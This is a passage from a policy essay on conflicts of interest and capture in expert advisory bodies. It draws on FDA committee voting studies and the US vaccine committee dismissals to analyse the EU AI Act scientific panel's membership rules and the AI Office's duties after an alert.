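The competitor result is odd because members with a tie to one company were more likely to vote in a rival's favor. Perhaps people who work with drug companies tend to think well of new drugs, whoever makes them. Or companies may hire the specialists who treat a disease, and those specialists may be keener on new treatments for it. Either explanation could hold without anyone having voted for financial gain. The result for members with ties to the drug's own maker is too imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

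*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings, according to the journal's publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016). It separated members with a tie only to the company whose drug was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors. The first group's odds of voting for the company were about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. The second group showed no significant bias. Members who sat on an advisory board for the company and none of its competitors had about five times the odds.

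If a member would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, odds of 1.5 mean a 60% chance of voting for the company, and odds of 5 mean 83%. A member who works for several rivals gains little by favouring one of them and can more easily afford to lose a client. But companies choose their advisers and may pick people who already believe in the drug, so the money didn't necessarily cause the votes.

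*Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) found no clear effect in one specialty. It analysed 476 votes at 34 meetings of the FDA's gastrointestinal drug committee from 1998 to 2018. Members with a conflict cast 74 of the votes, including 33 cast by members with a tie to the drug's maker. Those with a tie to the maker had 1.18 times the odds of voting for approval (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 2.39). That interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and the 1.5 that Pham-Kanter found, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

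The FDA screens members before a meeting, so all these studies could cover only the ties that the agency had allowed. The ties it considered too serious to allow may have had larger effects. Members also declared their own interests, and some may have left things out.

### Single votes and final results

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the majority didn't change sides at any meeting. The researchers came from Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

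Bias from conflicts of interest seldom changes a committee's decision, partly because the bias is small. If two members of an eleven-member committee each became ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, they would add an average of 0.2 yes votes, which matters only when the vote is very close. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes later research that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

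Conflicted members can decide the outcome of a vote when many of them attend the same meeting. In 2005 the FDA asked a committee about the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues cite an analysis in which members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have voted against two of the three drugs.

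Conflicts of interest have probably swayed some individual votes but rarely a final result. Recounting the votes without the conflicted members can't settle the matter completely, because anything they said to the other members may still have influenced the remaining votes.

### Patient and consumer representatives

FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, whose ties to industry are usually indirect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They identified the advocacy groups in which each representative was active and searched the groups' reports and websites for donors. (Kanter published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter.)

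At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded that year. At 11%, the funders included the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug company donors if they couldn't identify any. Many representatives held senior positions in their groups, such as director or board member.

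Representatives often didn't disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA's form covers them in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the affiliations affected votes.

*Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study of 112 speeches to the FDA's committee on painkillers and anaesthetics by patients and advocates who were not committee members. Speakers who disclosed a conflict had about six times the odds of supporting approval, although the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 28.6. Most of the disclosed conflicts were payments for travel and other meeting expenses. A company is more likely to pay the fare of a patient its drug has helped, so the payments may not have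 changed anyone's opinion.

An AI panel could have the same blind spot if it checked each member's own income but not who funds their employer.

### Waivers and the 2007 law

The FDA can grant a waiver to let someone with a conflict take part. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the agency's older test, which considered whether the interest was large enough to affect the person's work and whether the need for their expertise outweighed the conflict. The agency automatically excluded members only for large holdings, such as more than $100,000 in an affected company.

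In 2007 Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA advisory committee members to cases where the person's expertise was essential to the committee. The FDA's rules for applying the law generally disqualified a member if they, their spouse or a minor child had more than $50,000 in financial interests that the committee's work could affect, even if the committee needed that member. Congress relaxed the restrictions in 2012.

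On the gastrointestinal committee, every member who voted despite a conflict had a waiver. Khan and colleagues found that members with conflicts cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and between 6% and 10% afterwards, and that none of the later conflicts involved the drug's maker. The law may have helped, but the FDA had already tightened its disclosure rules in 2002.

The agency publishes the waivers it grants for formal financial conflicts. It has never published the separate authorisations it grants when a tie only looks like a conflict, such as a role in a group that the drug's maker funds. Kanter and Mankowitz cite an estimate that the agency grants these authorisations for 27% of meetings. An unpublished authorisation does little for credibility, because outsiders who later discover the tie won't know that anybody considered it.

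### Whether strict rules drain expertise

The usual argument against strict rules is that companies hire the best experts, so a panel without ties to companies will have to do without them. Pham-Kanter made a milder version of this argument to Relias Media, warning that a simple count of ties would lose "some good along with the bad". Lurie and colleagues give the example of an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

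But that meeting may have been a failure of planning. Temporary members and outside consultants cast 47% of the votes on the gastrointestinal committee, so the FDA can often find a specialist who isn't on the standing committee. The gastrointestinal committee also kept voting on new drugs after conflicts became much rarer. The argument needs evidence on whether the committee's advice got better or worse, but nobody seems to have measured that.

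Conflicts of interest may be harder to avoid in AI than in medicine because fewer people understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* estimated that a suitable lead scientist for the AI Office could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company.

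The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2024), in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, urged the Commission to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. It expected the Commission to find enough impartial academics easily, since European governments fund many of the best. But it also approvingly quoted a US official's remark that a "truly neutral academic expert" is increasingly rare. If that is right, a complete ban would be hard to apply.

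The Commission filled all 60 seats without appointing anyone who works for a developer, so a ban on current employment is workable. However, the filled seats don't show who was deterred from applying. The panel is most likely to lack recent knowledge of how developers train and monitor their models, and it can get some of this by questioning developers' staff without giving them a vote.

### What the EU rule allows

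Article 10 of the European Commission's rules establishing the panel bars members, during their term, from being employed by a developer or having any contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call for applications was stricter on paper and ruled out any contractual relationship. Read literally, that would exclude everyone who pays for a chatbot, so Article 10's narrower wording makes more sense. But it leaves officials to decide whether, for example, an agreement giving a researcher free computing credits could affect their independence.

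| Tie to a developer | Does Article 10 bar it during the term? | Does the form ask about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Yes | Yes, for the past five years |
| Consulting contract | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes, for the past five years |
| Shares | No | Yes, above €10,000 or 5% of the votes |
| Research support for the member's institution | No | Yes, for the past five years |
| Employer's contract to test models | No | Not by name |
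| Hope of a future job | No | No |

Even when Article 10 doesn't bar a tie, officials can refuse to appoint the applicant, exclude a member from certain tasks, or require them to abstain from a discussion or vote under the guidance. Members must update their declarations when circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who don't. Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced on euaiact.com, requires the office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts.

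The membership suggests which backgrounds are acceptable. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for developers. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, Apollo Research charges a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. Hjalmar Wijk led a 2024 study for METR, the nonprofit to which Anthropic has given unusually deep access. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, announced the appointment of one of its research scientists in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

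These backgrounds suggest that the Commission was willing to appoint people with experience of developers and evaluation groups. That seems sensible, because a panel without them would know much less about testing advanced models. None of the backgrounds is evidence of bias, and the Commission may have attached restrictions to any appointment. But an evaluation group may lose future work if it offends a developer, even when the developer provides only access and no money. The form should ask directly whether an applicant's employer has a contract or access agreement with a developer.

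The Commission publishes the members' declarations together with their biographies. This is better than the practice of the UN's AI panel, which Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises for not giving itemised disclosures for each member. But readers need both the name of the company behind a tie and the amount to judge how much the tie matters, and the EU form asks for the name but has no column for the amount. From 2002, FDA panel members gave the value of their interests in dollar ranges but didn't have to name a competitor, and Lurie and colleagues found that the share of disclosures naming one fell from 54% to 1%.

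Conflicts can also have legal consequences in the EU without proof of bias. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a drug by D&A Pharma because an expert consulted on it had links to a rival product. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties cites the judgment as a warning that developers could overturn decisions in the same way. An alert doesn't bind the developer, so a developer would be more likely to challenge whatever the AI Office does next. The office would be safer if it gathered its own evidence after an alert, but it would still have to explain why a member with a conflict had helped to write the alert.

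### Matching the remedy to the tie

It makes sense to exclude people from the panel for ties that are strong and easy to avoid. The Commission already excludes developers' employees and could also require members to sell any shares in AI developers. The panel would lose little expertise that way, since experts don't need to own shares to understand a model. It would lose far more if it banned everyone whose university has received money from a developer, and many of those people have no personal stake.

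Recusal, in which a member sits out a particular case, is better when the conflict comes from an employer's contract or a research grant. A member whose employer tests OpenAI's models can still work on an alert about another company if neither the member nor the employer has ties to it. But the member should also sit out the case if that company is a close rival of OpenAI.

Under the EU's 31-vote requirement, a recusal counts against an alert just as an absence does. In the earlier example, ten recusals would reduce the chance of an alert about a dangerous model from 93% to 45%. A developer could therefore benefit from offering grants to members' laboratories, because each new tie might remove a potential yes vote. The Commission should instead require a majority of the members entitled to vote on the case. With 50 eligible members, an alert would need 26 votes and have about a 90% chance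 of passing.

Experts with conflicts of interest can also contribute without voting, as the industry representatives on FDA committees do. This keeps their knowledge available, but they can still influence the decision. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion". The EU panel should therefore question such experts at a hearing, then ask them to leave before it discusses the alert.

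A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a developer and judging its models. A two-year ban on joining the panel after leaving a developer would deprive the panel of current expertise, because knowledge of how companies train models quickly goes out of date. It would be better to let former employees join immediately but keep them out of cases about their old company for two years. Those who still own its shares after that should stay out of these cases until they have sold them.

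To address the conflict created by the hope of a future job, rapporteurs could promise not to work for a developer they investigated until a year after the case closes, even if they have left the panel. The Commission can't threaten to dismiss someone who has already left, so it would have to put the promise in a contract, perhaps as a condition of paying a fee. The wait should be short, or fewer people will volunteer to be rapporteurs.

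Public money could make some ties to developers unnecessary. The EU doesn't pay members for alerts they start themselves, so the people who can afford to write them are those whose employers let them do it in working hours, and some of those employers receive money or access from developers. The Commission should pay for this work at the same rate as tasks the AI Office requests. It could also give members computing power and paid access to models, so they don't have to ask developers for favours. Payment would make members more dependent on the Commission, so the fee should be the same whether or not the panel sends an alert.

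For the ties that remain, the panel could recount its votes as Lurie and colleagues did. With each alert, it would report how many yes votes came from members with a declared tie to the developer or a rival, and whether the alert would have passed without them. This would work even with a secret ballot if the secretariat published only the totals.

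## Capture by industry, government or the host agency

A panel is captured when the whole of it is steered towards the interests of a company, a government, the host agency or one faction of experts. Recounting votes without the members who have conflicts of interest can't expose this if somebody has filled the panel with like-minded people who have no such conflicts. A minister who wanted to protect AI companies could appoint 60 professors who had no shares, grants or contracts to declare but had all previously written that fears about AI were exaggerated. That panel would probably never send an alert.

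An organization can also capture a panel without changing its members, by influencing its daily work. Whoever writes the panel's questions decides which topics the members leave out. Staff choose which papers the members read and often draft the text they sign. Pay affects which tasks get done, and control over publication affects who hears the result. The power to dismiss one member may make the others more cautious.

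Even a rule against conflicts of interest can be used to capture a panel. During President Trump's first term, the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists from its advisory committees if they held its research grants. The stated aim was independence from the agency, but the rule excluded many academics while people who worked for regulated companies could still serve.

### How to detect each kind of capture

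A company can influence a panel whose members depend on it for information and early access to its models, even if none of them are its allies. To check for this influence, an outsider could compare how the panel treats each developer with that developer's record of incidents and independent test results. If the panel had requested documents from three developers after serious incidents but not from a fourth with a similar record, it would need to explain the difference. Alerts will be too rare for a useful comparison, but document requests and hearings may be common enough.

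A panel's membership can itself be a warning sign of capture. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reports that seven members of the FDA's committee on compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix to order, had ties to businesses that deal in peptides. So many ties raise the question of how the FDA recruited the committee, whereas a single tie would concern only that member.

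A government can abolish a panel or fill it with its own people. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to cut their advisory committees by a third, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products*. Abolition is easy to see, but political appointments are harder to detect because a government that replaces members may simply want better ones. One check is to remove the names from the new members' CVs and ask outside scientists to score them against the published criteria for the job. If most fail, the government must have chosen them for some other reason.

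The host agency may steer the panel simply to avoid embarrassment. In *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, Zuckerman (2025), who runs a health research nonprofit, recalls that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, disliked being criticised for approving products that a committee had opposed. An agency with that worry will prefer questions that can't produce an awkward answer. The best defence is a log of every topic that members propose, recording who changed or dropped each one and why. The agency is steering the panel if its own topics usually reach the agenda and the members' topics usually don't.

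Capture by one school of thought is the hardest kind to prove, because the panel members who belong to it sincerely believe what they say. One test is to give the panel's evidence to a second group of experts, chosen for their different views, without revealing the panel's conclusion. If the second group reached the opposite conclusion, the panel's alert probably reflected its members' outlook more than the evidence. The test wouldn't show which group was right, but the AI Office would want to know about the disagreement before acting.

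This problem matters more in AI than in most sciences because researchers disagree about whether advanced models could cause a catastrophe. Several prominent members of the EU panel, including its chair and Yoshua Bengio, are known for their work on catastrophic risks. A developer that received an alert would point to these members, even though a few people out of 60 don't show what the rest think.

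### Temporary members at the FDA

An agency can also shape a single meeting by adding people to a committee. Chaudhry and colleagues counted who voted at 88 meetings on drugs from 2017 to 2021. Temporary members made up 658 of the 1,315 voters, almost exactly half. They compared the majority vote within each group with what the FDA did in the next twelve months:

| | Temporary members | Permanent members |
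|---|---|---|
| Majority matched the FDA's action | 77 of 88 (87.5%) | 71 of 88 (80.7%) |
| Majority differed from the FDA's action | 11 | 17 |
| Of those, favoured keeping the drug available | 9 of 11 | 10 of 17 |

"Keeping the drug available" here means approving it or leaving its safety label unchanged. So when temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they usually favoured the drug more than the agency did, while permanent members erred both for and against the drug.

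The difference may be due to chance. Chaudhry and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (P = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test on 9 of 11 against 10 of 17 gives P of about 0.25. Their detailed breakdown also shows nine cases for the permanent members, not ten. The gap in overall agreement with the FDA isn't significant either (P = 0.22).

In the same breakdown, there were 18 meetings at which only one of the two groups voted in line with the FDA's eventual decision, and at 12 of them that group was the temporary members. The FDA approved the drugs considered at eight of the 18 meetings. The temporary members had supported seven of those drugs, and the permanent members had supported one. This pattern is more suggestive, because an agency that added temporary members to help get drugs approved would produce it.

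But the same would be true of an agency that added people who know the subject, which is what temporary members are for. Specialists may read a trial much as the agency's own specialists do. The temporary members also sided with the FDA against five drugs that the permanent members wanted to approve. If the FDA were equally likely to side with either group, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about 24% of the time.

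The study therefore shows that choosing temporary members gives the FDA powerful influence over its panels, but not that the agency has misused it. The FDA could settle the question by drawing the temporary members for each meeting at random from a pool of qualified specialists chosen in advance. If the temporary members still agreed with the FDA more often than permanent members did, expertise would be the likely reason.

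### The US vaccine committee

The clearest recent case of a government using its power over a panel is the US government's dismissal of its vaccine committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, in June 2025. The committee has unusual influence for an advisory body because US law requires health insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts its advice. Members used to join in rotation, usually after scientific and medical organisations nominated them and officials vetted them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*.

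Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the dismissals by saying that industry had captured the old committee. California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel* quotes his promise that it would "no longer function as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". He also said he was putting public trust ahead of any agenda for or against vaccines. Both aims are proper, but if particular members had troubling ties, Kennedy could have removed only them. Removing all 17 changed the committee's outlook, and he named the first replacements two days later.

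Besides its vote on thimerosal, the new committee voted in September to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines, leaving the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee, apparently because even a panel the government had chosen was too slow or too uncertain.

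The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued Kennedy in July 2025 and later expanded the case to challenge the committee's new membership. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of the committee's 15 appointments, along with its votes and the January changes. The ruling, attached to the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, by Woodward and Zorn (2026), rests on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to its function.

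Murphy compared each member's record with the committee's charter, much as the CV test above would. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. Selecting members had previously taken about two years, but Kennedy's department chose its first appointees in four months or less. The ruling is preliminary, and Murphy didn't decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence over the committee. The ruling is strong evidence of poor selection, which makes capture more likely but doesn't prove it.

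The government's lawyers argue that the appointments harmed nobody, because the committee's advice has no effect until the CDC's director adopts it. They also object to a judge assessing each member's credentials. If the committee was unbalanced, they say, Murphy should have blocked only as many appointments as necessary and let the department restore the balance. That last argument has some merit. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The medical groups' lawyer replied that the block protected public health.

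The government has not appealed the parts of the order that suspended the votes and the January schedule. Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, a record of the case, listed no ruling on appeal as of late October. The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings.

Meanwhile, in December 2025, the government dropped a regulatory requirement that agencies write a plan for balancing each committee's membership. The CDC has renewed the vaccine committee until April 2028 under a rewritten charter, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) interprets the new wording as a sign of Kennedy's priorities.

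The court's remedy came nine months after the dismissals and left the country without a working committee. ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* reported in April that it was unclear whether insurers would cover some newly approved vaccines. An AI panel that was captured for nine months and then shut down could miss several generations of models.

### The FDA's expert panels

Marty Makary, who led the FDA in 2025, set up new expert panels alongside the agency's existing advisory committees. He called the committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive", and said that his panels were more "spontaneous" but still "robust". He also presented himself as an opponent of industry influence. One of his early directives limited the role of company employees on advisory committees, which the FDA said would reduce "perceived industry influence".

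Some of the complaint is fair. Zuckerman, who has taken part in hundreds of committee meetings, writes that some members don't seem to have read their papers and that the FDA sometimes appears to have "stacked the deck". The cost is harder to object to. FAS puts the operating cost of the committees that review medical products at $10.6 million for the 2024 financial year. That is about $280,000 for each of the 38 meetings the agency's committees held in 2024, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same committees.

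The expert panels saved time mostly by leaving out debate. Zuckerman says they met for about two hours, compared with about eight for an advisory committee. Eight to twelve people each spoke for a few minutes and took easy questions from officials. The public received no written evidence and couldn't speak. At the panel on hormone treatment for menopause, nobody challenged the speakers when they cited outdated studies or research on rodents. By contrast, Zuckerman has never seen an advisory committee without a range of opinion.

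The panels nevertheless affected policy. In July 2025 the hormone panel urged the FDA to remove the boxed warnings from these drugs. The agency announced in November that it would, and in February 2026 it approved new labels for six of the products. RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate* reports that Makary described the decision as "based on" the panel. It also reports that Daval and Kesselheim question whether such panels are lawful under the same balance requirement that Kennedy's appointments failed to meet. Removing the warnings may well have been right, but the recommendation of a panel that heard only one side is poor evidence that it was.

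After Makary left, the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, revived the advisory committees and decided to ask them about some of Makary's disputed decisions. They recovered quickly because a new commissioner wanted them, and another could drop them just as quickly.

### Who holds the levers over the EU panel

The European Commission's founding rules give most of the levers over the AI panel to the Commission itself:

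| Lever | Who holds it | Limits in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seats | Commission, after consulting the AI Board | No more than 60 |
| Appointment | Commission | Public call with set criteria; limits on nationality |
| Renewal after two years | Commission | None |
| Dismissal | Commission or AI Office | Only for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality |
| Chair and vice-chair | Commission | A majority of members recommends them |
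| Who works on a task | Commission, after consulting the chair | Members can volunteer |
| Staff | AI Office and Joint Research Centre | None |
| Rules of procedure | Panel majority | The secretariat must propose them and agree to them |
| Pay | Commission | Only for tasks that the AI Office requested |
| Publication | Secretariat | It can withhold secrets and "strategic interests of the Union" |

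Some of these limits are useful. The ones on nationality make it hard for any one country to take over the panel. If the Commission dismisses a member, it must normally choose a replacement from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria in the original call, so it can't easily bring in a favourite halfway through a term.

But the Commission is both the government and the host agency, since the AI Office is one of its departments. All 60 members' terms end in 2028, when the Commission could replace everybody without dismissing anyone or giving a reason, or appoint a smaller panel. The rules don't require it to accept the panel's choice of chair. The secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so the office's staff help decide which members should stay out of a case that might embarrass the office. The exception for "strategic interests" is vague enough to cover an opinion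 that is awkward for a European AI company.

Pay is the least visible means of influence over the panel, because the wording of Article 9 leaves members unpaid for alerts they initiate. The office could perhaps request an alert that members already wanted to write, since alerts are among the panel's listed tasks. But members would then need the office's approval to be paid for pointing out something the office had missed.

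None of this shows that the Commission has captured its panel. It appointed several people who are likely to be troublesome, and the rules may just reflect the habits of a body that runs many expert groups. Neglect is a more likely danger than capture. Someone who wanted to block every alert would need only 30 of the 60 members to vote no or stay away, and unpaid members with other jobs may stay away without being pressed to.

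### Safeguards and what they cost

Staggered terms would prevent the Commission from replacing the whole panel at once. If members served four years and a quarter of the seats came up each year, a new Commission would need two years to appoint 30 members, enough to block every alert, and three years to appoint 31, enough to send one. However, expertise in AI goes out of date quickly, and some members would still be serving four years after they last trained or tested a model. The terms should also be non-renewable, so that no member has to please the Commission to stay on, though the panel would then lose some of its best people just as they had learned the job.

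Staggered terms do little by themselves. The US vaccine committee already had them, but Kennedy could still dismiss every member on the same day. Protection from dismissal also does little if all the terms expire together, as they do in the EU.

The EU rules already come close to allowing removal only for cause, but they leave the AI Office to judge whether a member has stopped being independent and impartial. Someone outside the Commission, such as a retired judge, should confirm each dismissal. This would slow the removal of a member who had broken the rules, so the panel should be able to suspend that person from a case in the meantime. The listed grounds for dismissal omit failure to do any work. Adding this ground would be sensible, provided that voting against the AI Office's wishes could never count as such a failure.

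Outside nomination prevents the government from making the first choice of panel members. Scientific academies, universities and civil society groups could put forward two or three names for each seat, and the Commission would choose among them. But nominators also have interests and favourite theories, and one academy could fill a panel with people from its own school of thought. Kennedy removed medical organisations' representatives from the vaccine committee's working groups, including some from organisations that were already suing him, because he considered them "special interest groups". Using several nominating bodies with different outlooks would be safer than using one, but slower. If selection took two years, as it used to for the vaccine committee, an AI panel would always be out of date.

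An independent secretariat and budget would probably help the EU panel most, because they would protect it from neglect as well as deliberate steering. A few staff who answered to the chair could draft documents, check for conflicts of interest and chase absent members. The Commission could fix the budget for several years, so that it couldn't cut the money after an unwelcome alert. Judging by the FDA's costs, a single panel might need at most a few million euros a year. The more serious drawback is that staff outside the AI Office would know less about what it is investigating and find it harder to get a busy official to read a draft. The office should therefore appoint a liaison officer who can attend the panel's meetings but not its votes.

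### To whom an independent panel answers

One objection is that a panel protected in all these ways would answer to no one. An elected president chose Kennedy, who dismissed vaccine experts whom nobody had elected. On this view, advisers whom an earlier government appointed should not stand in the way if voters want a different policy. Isaac Belfer, a government lawyer, made a similar complaint about the lawsuit when he told Judge Murphy that the medical groups wanted the court to "supervise vaccine policy indefinitely".

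But Kennedy didn't need new advisers to change the policy. The CDC's director can modify or reject the committee's advice, so the department could have done that openly and defended its reasons. A government that replaces its advisers can instead present the new ones' advice as independent. Protecting a panel's members from being replaced still lets elected officials reject their advice, but makes it harder for officials to pass off their own decision as the panel's.

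The objection is stronger when a panel's advice has legal force. Elected officials have a reasonable claim to some control over a committee whose recommendations help determine what insurers must pay for. An alert about an AI model is much weaker. The panel is asking the AI Office to look at something, and the office can decline, so the EU can give the panel more independence than it would give a body that makes decisions.

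The panel should still be accountable. The European Parliament could question the chair in public every year about false alarms, missed dangers and the topics the panel turned down, but would have no power to dismiss members. Lawmakers could also vote in public to rewrite the panel's rules or abolish it.

Protecting a panel from government creates a risk that a faction will capture it. If one school of thought won most of the seats, the safeguards against interference by ministers would also protect its members from removal. Staggered terms, which slow a takeover, would equally slow its reversal. This is a good reason to limit members to a single four-year term and to have experts who disagree with the panel's majority review some alerts.

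## What must happen after an alert

Even a fully independent panel can't take a model off the market. Its alerts have an effect only if the recipient responds, and the law can require the recipient to do a lot or almost nothing.

### Four strengths of duty

The weakest duty a host agency can have is to read the alert. This takes very little effort and rules out the excuse that nobody saw the warning. Members can warn freely because a mistaken alert has few consequences. But a member who spends a month of unpaid evenings on an alert and hears nothing back will probably not write another.

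Officials who must answer an alert with written reasons have to make an argument, which is hard to do without studying the alert. The panel can also use the answer. If the office says the developer has already fixed the fault, members can check the fix, and if the office has misread the evidence, they can correct the mistake. Getting such answers should make members more willing to warn. The main danger is that officials will send a stock reply that would fit any alert.

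If the recipient of an alert must either act on it or publicly explain why not, a poor excuse will be embarrassing because other scientists can read it. The effect on panel members is harder to predict. Some will find it easier to justify the work if they know the public will see a response to their alerts, while others will hold back an early warning for fear that it will be publicly rejected.

Under the strongest duty, an alert has a fixed consequence whatever officials think of it. This prevents officials from stalling, but it makes false alarms more harmful. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a false alarm caused a loss of 5 units and a correct alert averted a loss of 50, so the panel should send an alert once the chance of danger reached 9%. If every alert took the model off sale for a month, a false alarm might cause a loss of 50 units, and the threshold would rise to 50/(50 +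 50), or 50%. Members would then withhold many alerts that the law allows them to send. Developers would also have more reason to sue over alerts and to lobby over who joins the panel.

The automatic consequence of an alert could be much milder, such as an order to preserve the model's logs and a copy of the model. This would burden the developer little, so it would hardly raise the threshold for issuing an alert.

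### Two weeks at the AI Office

Article 19 of the European Commission's founding rules for the panel requires the AI Office to evaluate each alert and decide whether to use its powers. The office has no duty to act on an alert, since the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use those powers.

The office has two weeks from the day it receives a "complete" alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives, and the two weeks start again from that day. The rules don't limit the number of questions. Suppose an alert arrives on 1 March and the office sends a question on 14 March. If the panel takes ten days to answer, the new deadline is 7 April. A second question on 6 April, also answered in ten days, would move the deadline to 30 April.

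They also don't make clear who should answer. Article 19 refers to "the requesting member", but an alert has no requesting member because it comes from a majority of the panel. The phrase seems to come from the article on document requests. The panel should name someone in each alert who can answer without another vote. The Commission should allow the office to restart the clock only once.

If the office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. It then has several powers:

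| Power | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act |
| Test the model | Documents were not enough, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert |
| Request safeguards against a danger | Tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
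| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Keep the model off the market before opening a case | There is an urgent risk of serious damage, and the developer appears to have broken the Act |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Article 91*, the second from its *Article 92* and the next two from its *Article 93*. A "request" under these articles is backed by fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

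The emergency power in the last row is newer and comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. For testing, the regulation also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights and all the access that the developer's own employees have, and appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without a public call.

The two-week deadline applies only to the decision to start. The office could meet it by sending the developer one letter on the fourteenth day, and Article 19 sets no deadline for ending the inquiry. The Commission can also end the inquiry by accepting a developer's offer to add safeguards, making the offer binding and declaring that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Once the office decides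 to act, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures, so three panel members should at least be able to comment on such an offer.

The AI Office can move quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. We don't yet know whether it will do more than request information. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up those requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

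### Closing an alert without reasons

If the office decides not to use these powers, it must close the alert, but the founding rules don't require it to tell the panel or the public why. This looks deliberate, because the same rules do require reasons when the office refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's own request for documents. The office must therefore explain why it refused a file requested by 20 members, but not why it closed an alert backed by 31.

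The July regulation has a similar gap. If another company's complaint led the Commission to open a case, the Commission must hear that company before closing it. It does not have to hear the panel when the panel's alert led to the case.

If the office doesn't give reasons, the panel may not know whether its alert succeeded. An alert can argue that a model belongs in the more strictly regulated class, and the Commission may respond by designating the model under Article 52, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But Article 19 requires the office to close any alert that doesn't lead to measures under Articles 91 to 93. Read literally, that rule would have the office close an alert it agreed with in the same way as one it thought had no merit.

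The panel could argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already requires the administration to explain why it closed an alert, because the Charter obliges it to give reasons for its decisions. Nobody has tested this argument, and a court might hold that closing an alert is not a decision about anyone's rights.

The public is in an even weaker position, because alerts aren't on Article 12's list of what the secretariat must publish. The list does include "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives as part of its tasks, which include sending alerts. A lawyer could therefore argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, but the argument is weak because the rules treat alerts separately everywhere else.

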